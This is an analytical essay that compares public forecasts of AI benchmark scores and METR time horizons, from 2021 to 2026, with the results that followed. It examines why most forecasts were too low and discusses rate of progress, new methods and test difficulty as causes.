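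AI systems that do research could change the result much more. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more work on methods to partly offset the slowdown. METR also thought that AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have since reached that length.

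The acceleration in 2026 is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between compute growth and capability growth. If compute alone had cut doubling times from seven months to 3.6, its annual growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 23-fold. Training compute has not grown nearly that fast, although companies' total spending on experiments is less well known. METR's change of tasks may explain part of the acceleration. Reasoning training, and perhaps AI's own contribution to research, are more likely causes than compute alone.

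The acceleration also changes which milestones a slowdown could delay. Whitfill and colleagues projected a one-month horizon in 2029 from a simple trend. At the pace of late 2026, it would arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so forecasts for that milestone can reasonably rely on the recent trend. Horizons of a year or more might not arrive until 2028 or later, so a forecaster should say how fast compute will grow and how much research AI will be doing by then.

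## How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Since 2021, people have publicly forecast benchmark scores for specific dates, using either their own judgment or fitted curves, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the forecasts were too low, by amounts that varied widely between tests.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the record score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MMLU and MATH tested language models, and MATH consisted of competition mathematics problems without answer choices. The other two benchmarks tested vision, one with videos of actions and one with CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool the system.

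Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The last column below divides the actual odds of success by the forecast odds, so 1 is a perfect forecast:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
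| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

Forecasters gave probability distributions, and the results on MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% intervals, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit his interval might have included the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026, with no such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50.3% by then, but the record reached that score in 2022.

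Professional forecasters typically combine base rates, trends and judgement, but there was little past data on the MATH benchmark to extrapolate from. It was only a few months old, and the record was 6.9%. Forecasts based on a compute trend would have been too low, because the test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. Google then released Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record to 50.3%.

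Minerva's result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been somewhat too high instead of far too low. The size of the miss therefore depended a good deal on luck, though the longer-range forecasts were also far too low. The median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%, but by 2025 models scored over 97% on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems.

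The second year went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt scored forecasts for June 2023, including his own from the previous July, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

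The rules of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecast. Soon after the deadline in Steinhardt's contest, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the contest didn't allow calculators.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together, 169 people in all, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. On four AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

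| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were surprised too. The superforecasters erred partly because they were slow to absorb news. In the first round, around the time Minerva appeared, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning against underestimating progress.

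Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. This could explain why AI experts did better on the AI questions, even if they didn't know more about AI. The climate questions suggest this explanation, because experts there also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and were less accurate as a result. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

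Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. That result covers all the subjects, including many where little changed, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the scores on MATH.

### A better year for forecasters

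Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Ratio of odds |
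|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

RE-Bench has no odds because its scores aren't percentages; on its scale, human experts score 1. The respondents' uncertainty was also reasonable, since between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark.

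Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and they used a mixture of methods. On RE-Bench, people whose forecasts fell in the middle relied most on past rates of improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and others argued that developers were training hard for this test. Their median forecast of 88% was almost the same as the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves gave for January 2026.

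One published forecast extended a linear trend. ForecastBench tests how well language models predict events, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that models were improving by about 0.016 points a year and estimated that they could match superforecasters in around a year. By July 2026 they probably had, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from July 2024 and comes from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. The trend may therefore have predicted when models would reach a fixed score, but not when they would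 match a good team of people.

### Todd's scoring and the FrontierMath miss

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18. Taking up to three times as long is more than a slight miss, and leaders' promises seldom name a benchmark, so the comparison is loose.

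Many of the figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined in August 2025. Several of the panel's questions concern the end of 2026, but any forecast that the record has already passed is certain to be too low:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
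|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

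Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030.

FrontierMath is not one fixed test. Its Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level. Todd's figures almost certainly refer to Tiers 1 to 3, because his 40% for the end of 2025 matches the 40.7% in Epoch AI's review of the survey. But the test changed between that score and the 94%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed five, leaving 295. (OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.)

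The repair probably accounts for some of the jump. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that a review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If no model could get credit on a third of the old test, a score of 40.7% would be 61% of the sound problems, and the rise to 94% would be 33 points instead of 53.

Even so, scores rose faster than Todd forecast. His two numbers, 32% for 2026 and 97% for 2030, imply a gain of about 1.1 logits a year. The reported scores rose by 3.1 logits in roughly nine months, which is about four times as fast, or about three times as fast if the starting score is 61%. Scores on the old version had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, a year before his date.

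Todd calls his panel forecasts rushed. Still, several months before the panel, the median respondent in the AI Digest survey had predicted 40% for a date one year earlier than the panel's.

### Rate, method and difficulty

A forecast can miss because progress in general was faster than expected, because someone found a new method, or because the forecaster misjudged how hard the test was for AI. These causes need different corrections, and the pattern of misses gives some idea of which one was responsible.

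Assuming the wrong rate of progress should cause misses in the same direction on many tests. Todd's own explanation fits this. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in score from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

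A new method makes scores jump on the tests it suits. In 2022, the forecast odds were wrong by a factor of seven on MATH but close on both vision tests, which is hard to explain by a general misjudgement of AI progress. Reasoning training had a similar effect on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. The median forecast from survey respondents who answered before o3 was about 30% below the final result, while forecasts from those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. Forecasters can therefore guess too low before a jump because they don't expect it, and too high afterwards because they expect another.

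Forecasters can allow for methods that don't exist yet, even though they can't extrapolate them. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. He thought he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18, and most of the listed improvements happened. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too.

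Forecasters' mistakes about difficulty tend to be specific to one benchmark. Some respondents expected slow progress on Cybench because its cybersecurity tasks seemed hard, and did not extrapolate from existing scores. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous. On OSWorld, pessimists assumed that models would need to be good at interpreting images of the screen, but models can do much of the test without images. Epoch AI points out that models can sometimes guess the answer to a FrontierMath problem from an informal argument, so the level of the mathematics is an imperfect guide to which problems they will solve. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the approximate maximum of 1.82.

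The 2026 FrontierMath miss probably had all three causes: capability grew faster than Todd assumed, reasoning models suited the test, and errors in the problems made early scores look further from the highest achievable score than they were.

### Few years and shared surprises

The record contains less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But two of the questions were about mathematics, and all four depended on how fast language models improved. Together they were closer to a single outcome to which superforecasters had given perhaps a 10% chance. Every set of forecasts here also covers some part of 2021 to 2026, and each included at least one large jump in scores from better reasoning. A forecaster who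 always guessed high would have looked skilled in those years but might do badly if progress slowed.

Some forecasts were too high. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public claims, including a prediction of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the record was still 48.4% in February 2026. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* was about how many of FrontierMath's unsolved research problems AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. It resolved to the lowest option, one or none.

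Success on benchmark questions also doesn't carry over reliably to science or the economy. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature in about 2054. Todd, who had assumed that exam problems with known answers were much easier for AI than original mathematics, gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for this question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that the one Millennium problem solved so far isn't much to go on.

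The AI Digest respondents, who forecast benchmark scores well, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which fell within only 58% of their 80% intervals. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated benchmark scores.

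Short-term accuracy is a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Its next group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.
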